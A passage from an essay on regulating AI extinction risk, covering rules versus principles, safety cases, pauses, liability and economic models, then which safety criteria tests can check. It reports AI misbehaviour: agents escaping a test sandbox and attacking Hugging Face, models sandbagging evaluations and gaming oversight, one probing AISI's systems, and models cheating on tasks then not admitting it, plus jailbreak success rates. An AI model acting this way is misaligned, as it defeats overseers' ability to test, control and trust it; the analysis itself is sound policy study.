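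However, a national law ends the race only among the labs it covers. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises Amodei's three-step plan. Labs would first give independent evaluators ongoing access, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Amodei admits that it would be hard to verify whether those states kept their promises.

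### Labs that never agreed to anything

Even if one lab builds a powerful AI that reliably does what its makers want, someone else could build one that doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, has remarked that if all you need is an object that does nothing dangerous, you could try a sponge. An AI that is merely harmless doesn't stop others from building a dangerous one, and people are safe only if nobody ever does.

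Yudkowsky's solution was a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned AI does something drastic to stop all the others. The standard example is melting every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. None of the leading labs appears to be planning anything of the kind, and it would be illegal. Some people who work on extinction risk therefore argue as follows:

1. Without a pivotal act, even a lab that has aligned its own AI depends on regulation to stop less careful developers.
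2. A system of regulation that could keep advanced AI from almost everyone could keep it from the leading labs too.
3. If governments could keep this up, they would prevent extinction even if nobody ever worked out how to align a powerful AI.

They conclude that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation and leave alignment to the industry.

The argument fails if aligned AI systems can protect people from unaligned ones. Its supporters doubt they can, but describe their view as a bet. One reader objected that a single aligned AI could detect and prevent dangerous rivals, which would make the world much safer even if some risk remained. The reply was that only a state could lawfully force people not to build AI, so the aligned AI would be helping to enforce regulation. This is a good answer about prevention, but much of defence doesn't require coercion. For example, an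 AI could repair security holes in other people's software with their permission.

Unless defence is easier than it looks, buy-in at one lab cannot be enough. But the regulation this argument supports would have to apply everywhere and last indefinitely, which is far more than a national law on chatbots would do. The claim that aligning one AI would not reduce the risk of extinction also goes too far. The leading lab's system may well be the first capable of taking control, so it matters a great deal whether that system is safe.

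### From principles to rules

All this still leaves the problem of what the rules should require. Schuett and colleagues offer a test for how specific a requirement can be. They apply it to each requirement separately, because a law can be exact about one thing and vague about another. Lawmakers should ask:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How important is it for companies to know exactly where they stand?
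- How closely do the companies' own interests match the purpose of the rule?

If people understand the risk poorly, a detailed rule may burden companies without protecting anyone, so a broad principle is usually better. Lawmakers then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the details. They should consider who knows most, who can revise the text quickly, whose interests fit the goal, and whether a higher authority can supervise the work.

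Regulation could require every lab to have a policy stating which dangerous abilities trigger which precautions. Schuett and colleagues would keep this requirement abstract for now, since experts disagree widely about which precautions are adequate. They would also keep the duty to test models abstract, because in 2024 they considered testing more art than science. But they thought lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report. The other requirements could become more exact as good practice became clearer.

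Amodei describes a similar progression in Anthropic's position. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation could easily have missed them. Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by 2026 the risks had become clear enough for binding rules modeled on aviation regulation. Under these rules, outside testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release.

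If a principle tells labs to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", the regulator still has to decide what level is acceptable. Delaying that decision helps if the regulator will know more later, which depends on the risk. People can learn a good deal about whether a model can break into computers by asking it to try, but much less about whether it would take control of a country if it could.

American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with specific rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s. The rules had not prevented the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, and many considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the labs.

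Schuett and colleagues also admit that the labs' conflict of interest could favour either rules or principles, because labs might abuse the freedom that a principle gives them, or they might game a rule. They propose close supervision, perhaps with regulators permanently stationed in the labs' offices.

### Making the developer prove its case

A government can also leave the safety criterion open and change what happens when nobody can define one. Ordinary inspection lets a lab go ahead unless an inspector finds a violation, while a safety case regime makes the lab wait until it has persuaded a reviewer that its system is safe. The safety case regime has an advantage when ignorance is the main problem, because the lab can't release a system if nobody knows whether it is safe.

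The reviewer would look for gaps in the lab's argument and could demand more evidence. Schuett and colleagues say this approach assumes that judging whether safety practices are adequate is much easier than specifying them. They think regulators have, or soon will have, some of the necessary expertise and can ask independent specialists for help with the rest.

Reviewers can often judge work they could not have produced, just as many people can find a mistake in a proof they could never have written. But a reviewer who finds no mistake still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If the evidence comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests, the reviewer cannot judge it any better than the lab can. Arnold and Greenblatt disagreed about whether misalignment is gone or merely hidden, and a reviewer would find that question just as hard. A reviewer who was strict about the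 burden of proof would refuse approval. If every lab failed for this reason, the result would be a ban, and a regulator probably could not sustain a ban that no legislature had voted for.

Amodei's proposal is weaker on the burden of proof than a safety case, which requires the lab to show that its model is safe. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if it concluded, after outside testing, that the risks were unacceptable, so in practice somebody would have to show that the model was dangerous.

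A review before release may also come too late. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight. A law that applied only at public release would not have covered that model. To deal with loss of control, a lab would have to make its case before using a model internally, and perhaps before training it.

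Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described two proposals for letting other people judge the labs' safety in a discussion under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay that opposes giving governments more control over AI. Under the smaller one, labs would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. They would also have to publish a document explaining what goals and limits their AIs are supposed to have, and why they believe the AIs have them. If a lab's whole argument was that it had trained the model to behave and had seen no signs of deception, everyone would at least know that it had no better argument. The proposal needs no official criterion because nobody would have to approve the document, but for the same reason it would not stop a lab from going ahead.

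Kokotajlo's larger proposal would confine AGI research to a single United Nations project. Member countries would vote on each major training run after their own experts had argued about the safety case. The standard would then be whatever convinced enough of the voting countries.

### Limiting the activity itself

A regulator can enforce a pause or a cap on computing power without judging whether a model is safe. It only has to find out who is breaking the limit and make them stop, so its inspectors need to understand chips and data centres rather than a model's goals.

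Without a criterion for safety, it is also hard to decide how long the pause should last. Those who would deny everyone advanced AI for as long as necessary need some way to tell when it is no longer necessary. A cap has the same problem from the start, since its level depends on how dangerous people think larger models are.

A pause with a fixed end date avoids this question. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would bring roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause and raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. He called the estimate of half only an initial guess.

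Matthew Barnett, who was more sceptical, worked out how much such a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to benefit people alive today. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's population died each year. If advanced AI would prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean losing roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. The pause would therefore have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Barnett thought it might, but wasn't convinced by the explanations he had heard of how a pause would help. He put the total risk at not much more than 10%, which left little room for a reduction as large as the one Kokotajlo expected. The calculation makes the generous assumption that AI would end most deaths almost at once, which weakens the case for a pause. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the case much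 stronger.

A one-year pause has to come at the right time. If it comes too early, researchers will spend the year studying systems that are too weak for them to learn much about the dangerous ones. Somebody therefore has to recognise when AGI is close. That depends on what models can do, which is easier to test than whether they are safe. But the pause would end after a year even if the researchers had learned nothing.

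### Whether governments would make things worse

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay is an attack on the assumption that a danger created by companies is a reason to involve governments. Most of the harm from an extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They do have strong reasons to compete with other countries' armed forces and to do favours for well-organised groups. Tabarrok gives three examples:

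- Governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, but they still raced to build nuclear weapons while the civilian power industry stagnated.
- At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for musicians and local news.
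- The American environmental movement of the 1970s won a powerful law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes construction projects go through lengthy reviews. Today it delays solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

Kokotajlo replied that people who want regulation to prevent extinction know that regulation often goes wrong, but think the world is in even more danger without it. Surgery also goes badly at times, and people still operate on patients who would otherwise die. He favoured specific measures that he thought would work, not AI regulation in general. Elsewhere, Tabarrok answered that campaigns for specific measures can backfire too. The environmentalists got the powers they had asked for, and the government later used those powers for other purposes.

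Another commenter asked why anyone who distrusts governments for looking only to the next election would rely on companies that look only to the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that companies plan better for the future. He gave the example of a farmer about to retire, who won't exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. This works for soil because the next owner will pay for it. But in an extinction, a lab's owners would lose only their own lives and property, and their share price does not reflect what everyone else would lose.

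Two of Tabarrok's examples also look different to someone who wants AI development to slow down. The environmental law and the nuclear rules both held back an industry for decades, and an advocate of a pause would welcome the same effect on large training runs. But the exemptions should worry that advocate. If armed forces could keep building the most powerful systems, a rule that restrained everyone else might achieve very little.

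Richard Ngo, who also commented, had the more serious worry that the measures the most pessimistic people consider sufficient have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either by leading to totalitarian rule or by handing AI to governments that are worse than companies at aligning it. He quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's advice to people who think everything is doomed, to avoid making things worse, because their best hope is that they are mistaken. Kokotajlo asked which actual proposals would cause such a catastrophe. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thought that AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly for that reason.

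Ngo's warning applies most strongly to rules that give a few governments control of AI, and Kokotajlo's United Nations project comes close to doing that. The warning barely applies to a duty to publish safety arguments.

### How rules misfire

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn describes how regulation could fail in four short stories, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. 1a3orn doesn't expect all four stories to happen, but does expect strict AI laws to produce more than one of these patterns.

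In one story, a safety researcher is worried about a new model's abilities but has to spend her time on a minor flaw in its face recognition, because only the flaw breaks a rule. Congress passed the rules before anyone invented the technique that worries her. In another, the regulator keeps refusing a small group computing power for a harmless study of how models work inside, while approving large requests from defence contractors who know how to fill in the forms.

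The remedies for these two failures conflict. Broad principles would have freed the safety researcher from the outdated rule, as Schuett and colleagues intend. But principles also give officials more discretion, which they may use to favour the companies they already know.

The other stories concern bans and licences. In one, the United States shuts down its labs and researchers move to countries such as India and Australia. Within a few years AI is as advanced as before, but the people who control it care less about safety. In the last story, a licence requirement for large models outlaws the useful open ones, which anyone could download and study, and three companies end up producing most of what the country makes.

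The story about research moving abroad is a strong objection to a national ban but a weak one to an international agreement. A milder version of it applies to almost any rule, which is why enforcement matters at least as much as wording. The most responsible labs are the most likely to comply fully, so a poorly enforced law could slow them down and let others catch up. A leading lab might then lose the months when its systems are close to the dangerous ones and alignment research would be most useful.

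### Who would regulate, and for whom

Every approach that relies on judgement needs people with good judgement. Schuett and colleagues say that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, which also hold private information about what their models can do. Labs can offer researchers much higher salaries than other institutions can, and unrestricted access to the models. The head of a powerful AI regulator would need to understand the technology very well, and people who do may not want a job that is largely administration and politics.

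Governments can borrow expertise. Amodei's plan would give outside organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, access to a lab similar to what the lab's own staff have. Somebody in government would still have to decide what to do when evaluators disagreed. Schuett and colleagues think regulators should eventually be able to judge a safety case by themselves. Until then, they want regulators and labs to work closely together so that the government can learn from the labs, though they recognise that this makes it easier for the industry to capture its regulator.

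People who complain of capture often have different worries. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because they are asking for protection from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who objected to a small group of companies writing the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argues that Anthropic can afford to comply with complicated requirements but a ten-person start-up cannot.

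These critics describe a regulator that is too hard on small companies. Schuett and colleagues would limit the strict requirements to the few companies that build frontier systems, which would spare most start-ups. Any barriers that remained would raise prices and concentrate power, but would not obviously make extinction more likely.

Kokotajlo fears a regulator that is too soft on the large labs. In 2024 he thought the measures governments were considering, mostly tests followed by precautions, were likely to end in a "selective pause" that would spare the big corporations, which most needed to pause. His disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. A general pause appealed to him because a simple rule is harder to corrupt than a complicated one. But he didn't expect one to happen, because he thought the corporations were too powerful, and he thought some of the more complicated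 proposals were both better and easier to pass.

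## What economic models say about regulating what cannot be measured

Economists have modeled what happens when one party can check only part of another's work. Most of these models describe employees, builders or polluting firms, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator who can test some kinds of safety and not others. The models can't be used to measure how dangerous AI is, but they are useful because people have to state their assumptions to build them, and a small change in those assumptions can turn a helpful rule into a harmful one.

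### Rewards for the part a regulator can test

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to pay.

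In the model, an employer gives a worker several tasks and can measure the results of only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it, but also draws attention away from the other tasks. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can easily see whether the job is finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner should pay a fixed price and offer no bonus for punctuality. This relies on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer prefers if every division takes the same effort.

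A lab under regulation is in a similar position. Suppose it spends *m* units of effort on kinds of safety that a regulator can test and *u* units on kinds that nobody can test. Its safety is the smaller of *m* and *u*, because a system with a serious weakness is unsafe however strong it is elsewhere. Using invented numbers, suppose also that the lab would do the first 4 units of effort anyway, so they cost nothing. Beyond that, a total effort of *t* costs (*t* − 4)²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

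- **No penalty.** The lab spends its 4 free units. It has no reason to refuse an even split, so it can choose *m* = 2 and *u* = 2, and safety is 2.
- **A test.** The regulator sets penalties that make each unit of *m* worth 2 to the lab. The lab adds effort until another unit would cost more than 2, which happens at *t* = 6. Since *u* earns nothing, all 6 units go into *m*, and safety is 0.
- **A test and a reason to care about the rest.** The lab also values *u* at 2 per unit, or an inspector can judge *u* and reward it equally. The lab still spends 6 units but no longer gains by neglecting *u*. It can choose 3 and 3, and safety is 3.

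The test made the lab work harder in both cases, but it destroyed safety at the lab that cared only about its score.

The assumption that a lab values *u* for its own sake is a little artificial. Without a test, such a lab would put all its effort into *u*, and its safety would again be 0. A lab with real buy-in would value actual safety, say at *v* per unit. Moving a unit of effort from *m* to *u* then adds 2 to the lab's penalties and gives it safety it values at *v*, so it balances the two kinds of work only if *v* is more than 2. The table gives the results for three labs.

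| Value the lab puts on each unit of actual safety (*v*) | Safety without the test | Safety with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

Rules and buy-in can therefore complement each other. The test adds half a unit of safety at the lab that cares most, which would have done fairly well without it. At the lab that cares a little, the test eliminates everything that its concern would have achieved. Heavier penalties make this worse, because with a test worth 4 per unit, a lab would avoid this loss only if *v* were above 4. A regulator that can't observe how much a lab cares risks this loss when it raises the penalty. The drop to exactly zero comes from assuming that effort moves freely between tasks, and a real lab would presumably shift its effort more gradually.

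Many safety rules set a minimum and offer no reward for exceeding it, and these rules do less damage. An indifferent lab that must reach *m* = 2 still has 2 free units left for *u*. A minimum of 3 leaves only 1 free unit for *u*, and safety falls to 1. A minimum of 4 leaves none.

Rewarding an indifferent lab for the tested part of safety can also improve the untested part if work on one makes the other easier, as Holmstrom and Milgrom show for teachers. For example, to pass a test, a lab might build tools for reading a model's internal workings and then find that they also reveal dangers no test covers.

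### Limits on competing work

So far, safety has been the only use for the lab's free effort in the example. Suppose the lab can also work on making its models more capable, and each unit of that work earns it 1. Without regulation, it will spend 5 units on capability and none on safety. A test worth 2 per unit moves its effort into *m*, but *u* and safety are both still 0. If the regulator instead forbids the capability work, the lab can go back to spending 2 units each on *m* and *u*.

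Holmstrom and Milgrom draw the same conclusion about employees. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the temptation to do something else, and should rely more on prohibitions when the task is hard to measure. So a salesperson on commission may have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary. The employer may also ban personal phone calls completely because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the working day.

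This supports the caps and pauses that some people want for AI, at least if competition is what keeps labs from working on the parts of safety that aren't tested. But in the model, the employer sometimes has to forbid a valuable activity simply because the worker would spend too much time on it. A cap also frees effort without directing it to safety, so a lab that did not care at all about safety might spend that effort on something else the rule didn't forbid.

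Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards. A government could imitate this by penalising labs that fail tests and paying independent researchers a fixed salary to study the dangers that tests miss. But some tasks can't be separated. A factory worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, and a lab makes many of the decisions that affect safety while training the model. Outside researchers could find a problem, but they could not make those decisions.

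### Deciding before the act or after it

Lawmakers can put off deciding what conduct is safe. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of deciding before and after people act. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. A court decides what a standard requires, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when it later judges what a particular driver did. (A "performance standard" uses the word differently.) Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and apply, because drivers and judges have to work out what a standard requires each time.

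The choice therefore depends partly on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 11 per case. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 9 cases. Only a few companies build frontier models, and these models differ from one another and soon become outdated, so this reasoning favours standards.

A standard also lets a court find a practice careless even when it is common across an industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found the owner careless, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. No regulator had to foresee the problem. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could use voluntary AI safety standards in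 the same way, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

Other tugboat owners have a reason to buy radios because a court might hear a case against them too. There would be no trial after human extinction, so a standard that courts apply only after the harm gives a lab no reason to prevent extinction. Courts could still punish reckless conduct that happened to do no harm, such as giving an untested model access to the computers that store it. Somebody would have to discover the conduct and recognise it as reckless in time.

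Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that by the time people understand what an AI system can do and how it affects the world, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good at the start, when officials know the least. Waiting usually gives decision-makers more information, but the case for acting can weaken in the meantime. Kolt and colleagues also doubt that detailed rules can anticipate every contingency, so they don't recommend writing all the rules now.

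One option is to write a broad standard and have officials apply it to each model before the lab uses it, as in a safety case regime. Each review costs as much as applying a standard after an accident, which may be acceptable for a few models a year. As with a rule, the decision comes before the harm, but officials have to make it without the evidence a court would have after an accident.

### Harm that exceeds what a firm can pay

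Another weakness of suing after the event is that, even if the courts survive, the defendant may be unable to pay in full what they order. Lawyers call such defendants "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that firms as well as individuals can be judgment proof.

Shavell (1983) had already worked out the effect on safety in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But the firm can't lose more than its assets, *y*, and victims sue it only with probability *q*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), and usually spends too little.

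Suppose, for example, that the probability of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), with all amounts in billions of dollars. The best level of care is √*h* − 1. If an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, the firm should spend $99 billion on care, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident. A firm with $100 billion in assets that is certain to face a lawsuit will spend only $9 billion, which leaves a 10% chance. It would spend the same if the harm were a hundred times greater. In an extinction, *q* is zero, so the threat of a lawsuit over that harm adds nothing to the firm's spending on care.

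Compulsory insurance is one possible response to the problem of limited assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that it tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. An insurer would therefore need the same measure of safety that the regulator lacks. The insurance would also have to be large enough to cover the damage. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get, even though the damage could be greater.

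Regulation avoids these problems in Shavell's model because a firm must take the required care whatever its assets. But the regulator can't tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it must require the same care of all of them. Using the same formula, suppose half the firms could do $100 billion of harm and the other half $4.9 trillion. The regulator would set the minimum at $49 billion for everyone, although the safer firms need only $9 billion and the dangerous ones need $69 billion. Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is usually best, because the threat of lawsuits can push some dangerous firms above the minimum. If a firm's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing and regulation alone is best.

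Extinction is the extreme case of this, so the model gives a strong reason to prefer regulation to liability, but no reason to think regulation would be enough. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows how much each dollar spent on care reduces the risk and can make firms spend it. People who doubt that anyone can specify existential safety reject that assumption.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer drop part of this assumption and let both courts and regulators misjudge whether a firm should take precautions. Regulation can still help, and it may even be right to replace lawsuits with regulation if the activity's benefit to society exceeds the expected harm from too little care. People disagree about whether training the most powerful models meets that condition.

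### Who decides the cases a law leaves open

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly and that a contract can take account of everything the parties can observe. Other economists start from the fact that contracts are incomplete, meaning that no contract can cover every case. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. They called this right "residual control" and treated it as the essence of ownership. Someone who expects to have the final say over these decisions has more reason to invest in the project beforehand than someone who expects to be overruled.

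A safety law is incomplete in the same way. Under most laws the lab has residual control, because it may do anything the law doesn't forbid. A licence or a safety case regime gives that control to the government. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whose judgement to trust in situations the rules don't cover.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give workers more freedom when the workers bear more of the financial consequences of their performance. This principle also helps in deciding how much discretion to give a lab. A lab would bear only a tiny share of the harm from human extinction, which is a good reason not to let it decide the cases the rules leave open.

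However, the right to decide gives little control to someone who lacks information. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever determines the decision in practice. A busy manager with no independent information often approves whatever a well-informed subordinate suggests. Similarly, a regulator who relies on a lab's account of its own model could have full formal authority but almost no real authority. The lab's buy-in could therefore matter even under a strict licensing law, because a lab that shares the regulator's aim has less reason to withhold bad news.

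Control can also change hands when a warning sign appears. In Aghion and Patrick Bolton's 1992 model of business finance, an entrepreneur runs the firm while things go well, and the investor takes control after a bad signal. An AI law could similarly let a lab decide for itself until an agreed warning sign appears, after which the lab would need the government's permission. Lawmakers would need a sign that both sides could verify, but it would only have to indicate trouble, not fully define safety. However, a deceptive AI model might never trigger it.

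Kolt and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets officials change certain provisions without a new statute, but that it is unclear what information would lead them to add a system to the high-risk list or remove one.

When something unforeseen happens to a business, the parties to a contract can usually renegotiate, and Grossman and Hart assume that they will. But a lab and a government could not renegotiate the law after losing control of an AI system.

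### A weak standard that makes a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI regulation directly, with a regulator and two firms. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The paper represents safety as a single number. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms, and the firms agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

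In the simplest example, revenue equals the safety of the finished product. If the two firms split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns a profit of 3/16, or about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. The product was already safer than that, but the generalist can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist does all the work and makes almost nothing. With an equal split of revenue, the same thing happens at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a badly chosen minimum can reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and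 colleagues prove that for any division of revenue in which neither firm takes everything, some minimum backfires in this way.

Stronger standards on both firms have the opposite effect. If the generalist must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must then raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal promise would not achieve this, because once the generalist had done its share, the specialist would gain by stopping at 0.75. That would raise the specialist's profit to about 0.31 and cut the generalist's to 0.125. The generalist would anticipate this and do less, whereas a law lets each firm rely on the other to do its share.

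Companies may therefore have an honest reason to ask for regulation. But if the regulator doubled both minimums again, neither firm would make any profit. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms chose the product's capability as well as its safety. They found that weak rules backfired in some games and that rules helped both firms in others.

The two firms make one product together, so the model doesn't represent a race between rival labs. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that the regulator can measure safety exactly. Neither assumption fits extinction risk well. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a chatbot that is slightly less likely to cause human extinction, since most of the benefit would go to other people. The warning about where to place a rule is more widely useful. If a law applies only to businesses that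 adapt AI models, the labs have a reason to leave safety work to them, and those businesses may be unable to fix a dangerous model.

### Assumptions that the models cannot test

The discouraging result in the lab example comes largely from assuming that actual safety is the smaller of *m* and *u*. If safety were their sum, so that good work on one part could make up for neglect of the other, the same test would raise safety from 4 to 6. A regulator who believed this should introduce the test even at a lab that cared only about its score.

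The disagreement over Anthropic's bumpers approach is partly about this assumption, because a few good checks can make up for untestable weaknesses only if no single one is fatal. The mathematics is correct whether or not that is true of AI, so it can't settle the question.

Shavell's function *p*(*x*) has the same problem. An insurer can estimate how much better brakes reduce the risk of a crash, because there have been millions of crashes. Nobody has comparable figures for how much a billion dollars of alignment research reduces the chance of losing control of an AI system. The models also treat a lab as a single decision-maker with fixed values, so they leave out how a rule might change how much the lab's staff care. In the lab example, regulation would raise *v* if it built careful habits, and might lower it if staff thought the rules were pointless.

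## Experiments on AI models: which safety criteria can be tested

The usefulness of a safety test depends on how much of safety it covers, which experiments can partly determine for AI. A regulator choosing a safety criterion today could ask whether a model can do something dangerous, whether the lab can stop thieves from copying it, whether the model cheats on its tasks, or what it is ultimately trying to achieve. The table ranks these criteria from most to least testable. The ranking is a judgement, and the first two are close.

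| Criterion | What a test can show today | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | That a model has an ability, if it succeeds | Whether a model that failed could have done better |
| Security of the model's weights | That a protection is missing, or that a certain attack works | Whether a more skilled attacker would get in |
| Cheating on tasks | How often a model cheats on one set of tasks | How often it cheats elsewhere, and how much the judge missed |
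| Underlying aims | That something is wrong, if the model misbehaves | Whether good behaviour comes from good aims |

### Dangerous capabilities

One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. If it breaks into a well-defended practice network, testers can conclude that it is able to do so without knowing why it did. Governments can already run such tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and covers computer security, chemistry and biology.

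Testers can also measure how well a lab's safeguards stop people from using these abilities. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's staff needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a model from a later generation. They could still bypass the safeguards on every system they tested.

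Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, reports that a single attempt to get forbidden help with a biological weapon succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A law could cap this rate, and independent checkers could agree on whether a model met the cap, but they would also have to agree on how many attempts to allow. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 attempts with a 2.9% success rate would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts resemble one another, so the calculation is only a guide, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

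A model's failure at a dangerous task is harder to interpret than a success, because the testers may not have found the instructions or tools that bring out its full ability. Labs therefore often report only that they can't rule an ability out. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's safety report on that model. Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, Argon was approaching the company's thresholds for helping with major cyberattacks, providing dangerous biological information and undermining human oversight. A law can put the burden of this uncertainty on the lab by requiring extra precautions whenever the lab can't rule out an ability.

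The model itself may cause the failure. A model can deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". o3 had mentioned this option in its written reasoning. OpenAI's report on the much newer GPT-6 Astra includes examples of sandbagging, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The report also describes "oversight gaming", in which the model reasons about how people are assessing it and acts in a way that can undermine the assessment. OpenAI said this doesn't mean that Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

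Labs now check for sandbagging, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in the chapter on chemical and biological dangers. Scores keep rising, so models are evidently not hiding most of their abilities. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model could pass the test that mattered by hiding just one ability.

### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, so protecting them is an obvious requirement. Much of this protection is ordinary computer security. An inspector can check who has access to the weights and whether an attempt to copy them would raise an alarm, and can hire specialists to try to steal them.

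A lab fails if the specialists succeed, but even if they don't, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money still might. The attacker may also be an AI system that the lab is running. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a test that AISI had set up wrongly, so that no model could solve it. One model kept trying, attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. A lab whose protections are good enough for one model may therefore need stronger ones for the next.

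The bigger obstacle for a regulator is lack of access. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that labs increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. According to Inc. Russia (2026), they also wrote that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to those limits. A law could give inspectors access without anyone first having to learn more about AI.

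### Cheating on tasks

AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. In a study published in July 2026, AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated at some point, though nobody had told them to. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. The stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones. AISI took this as a sign that a lab's training matters more than a model's raw ability. If so, labs can reduce cheating by changing how they train their models.

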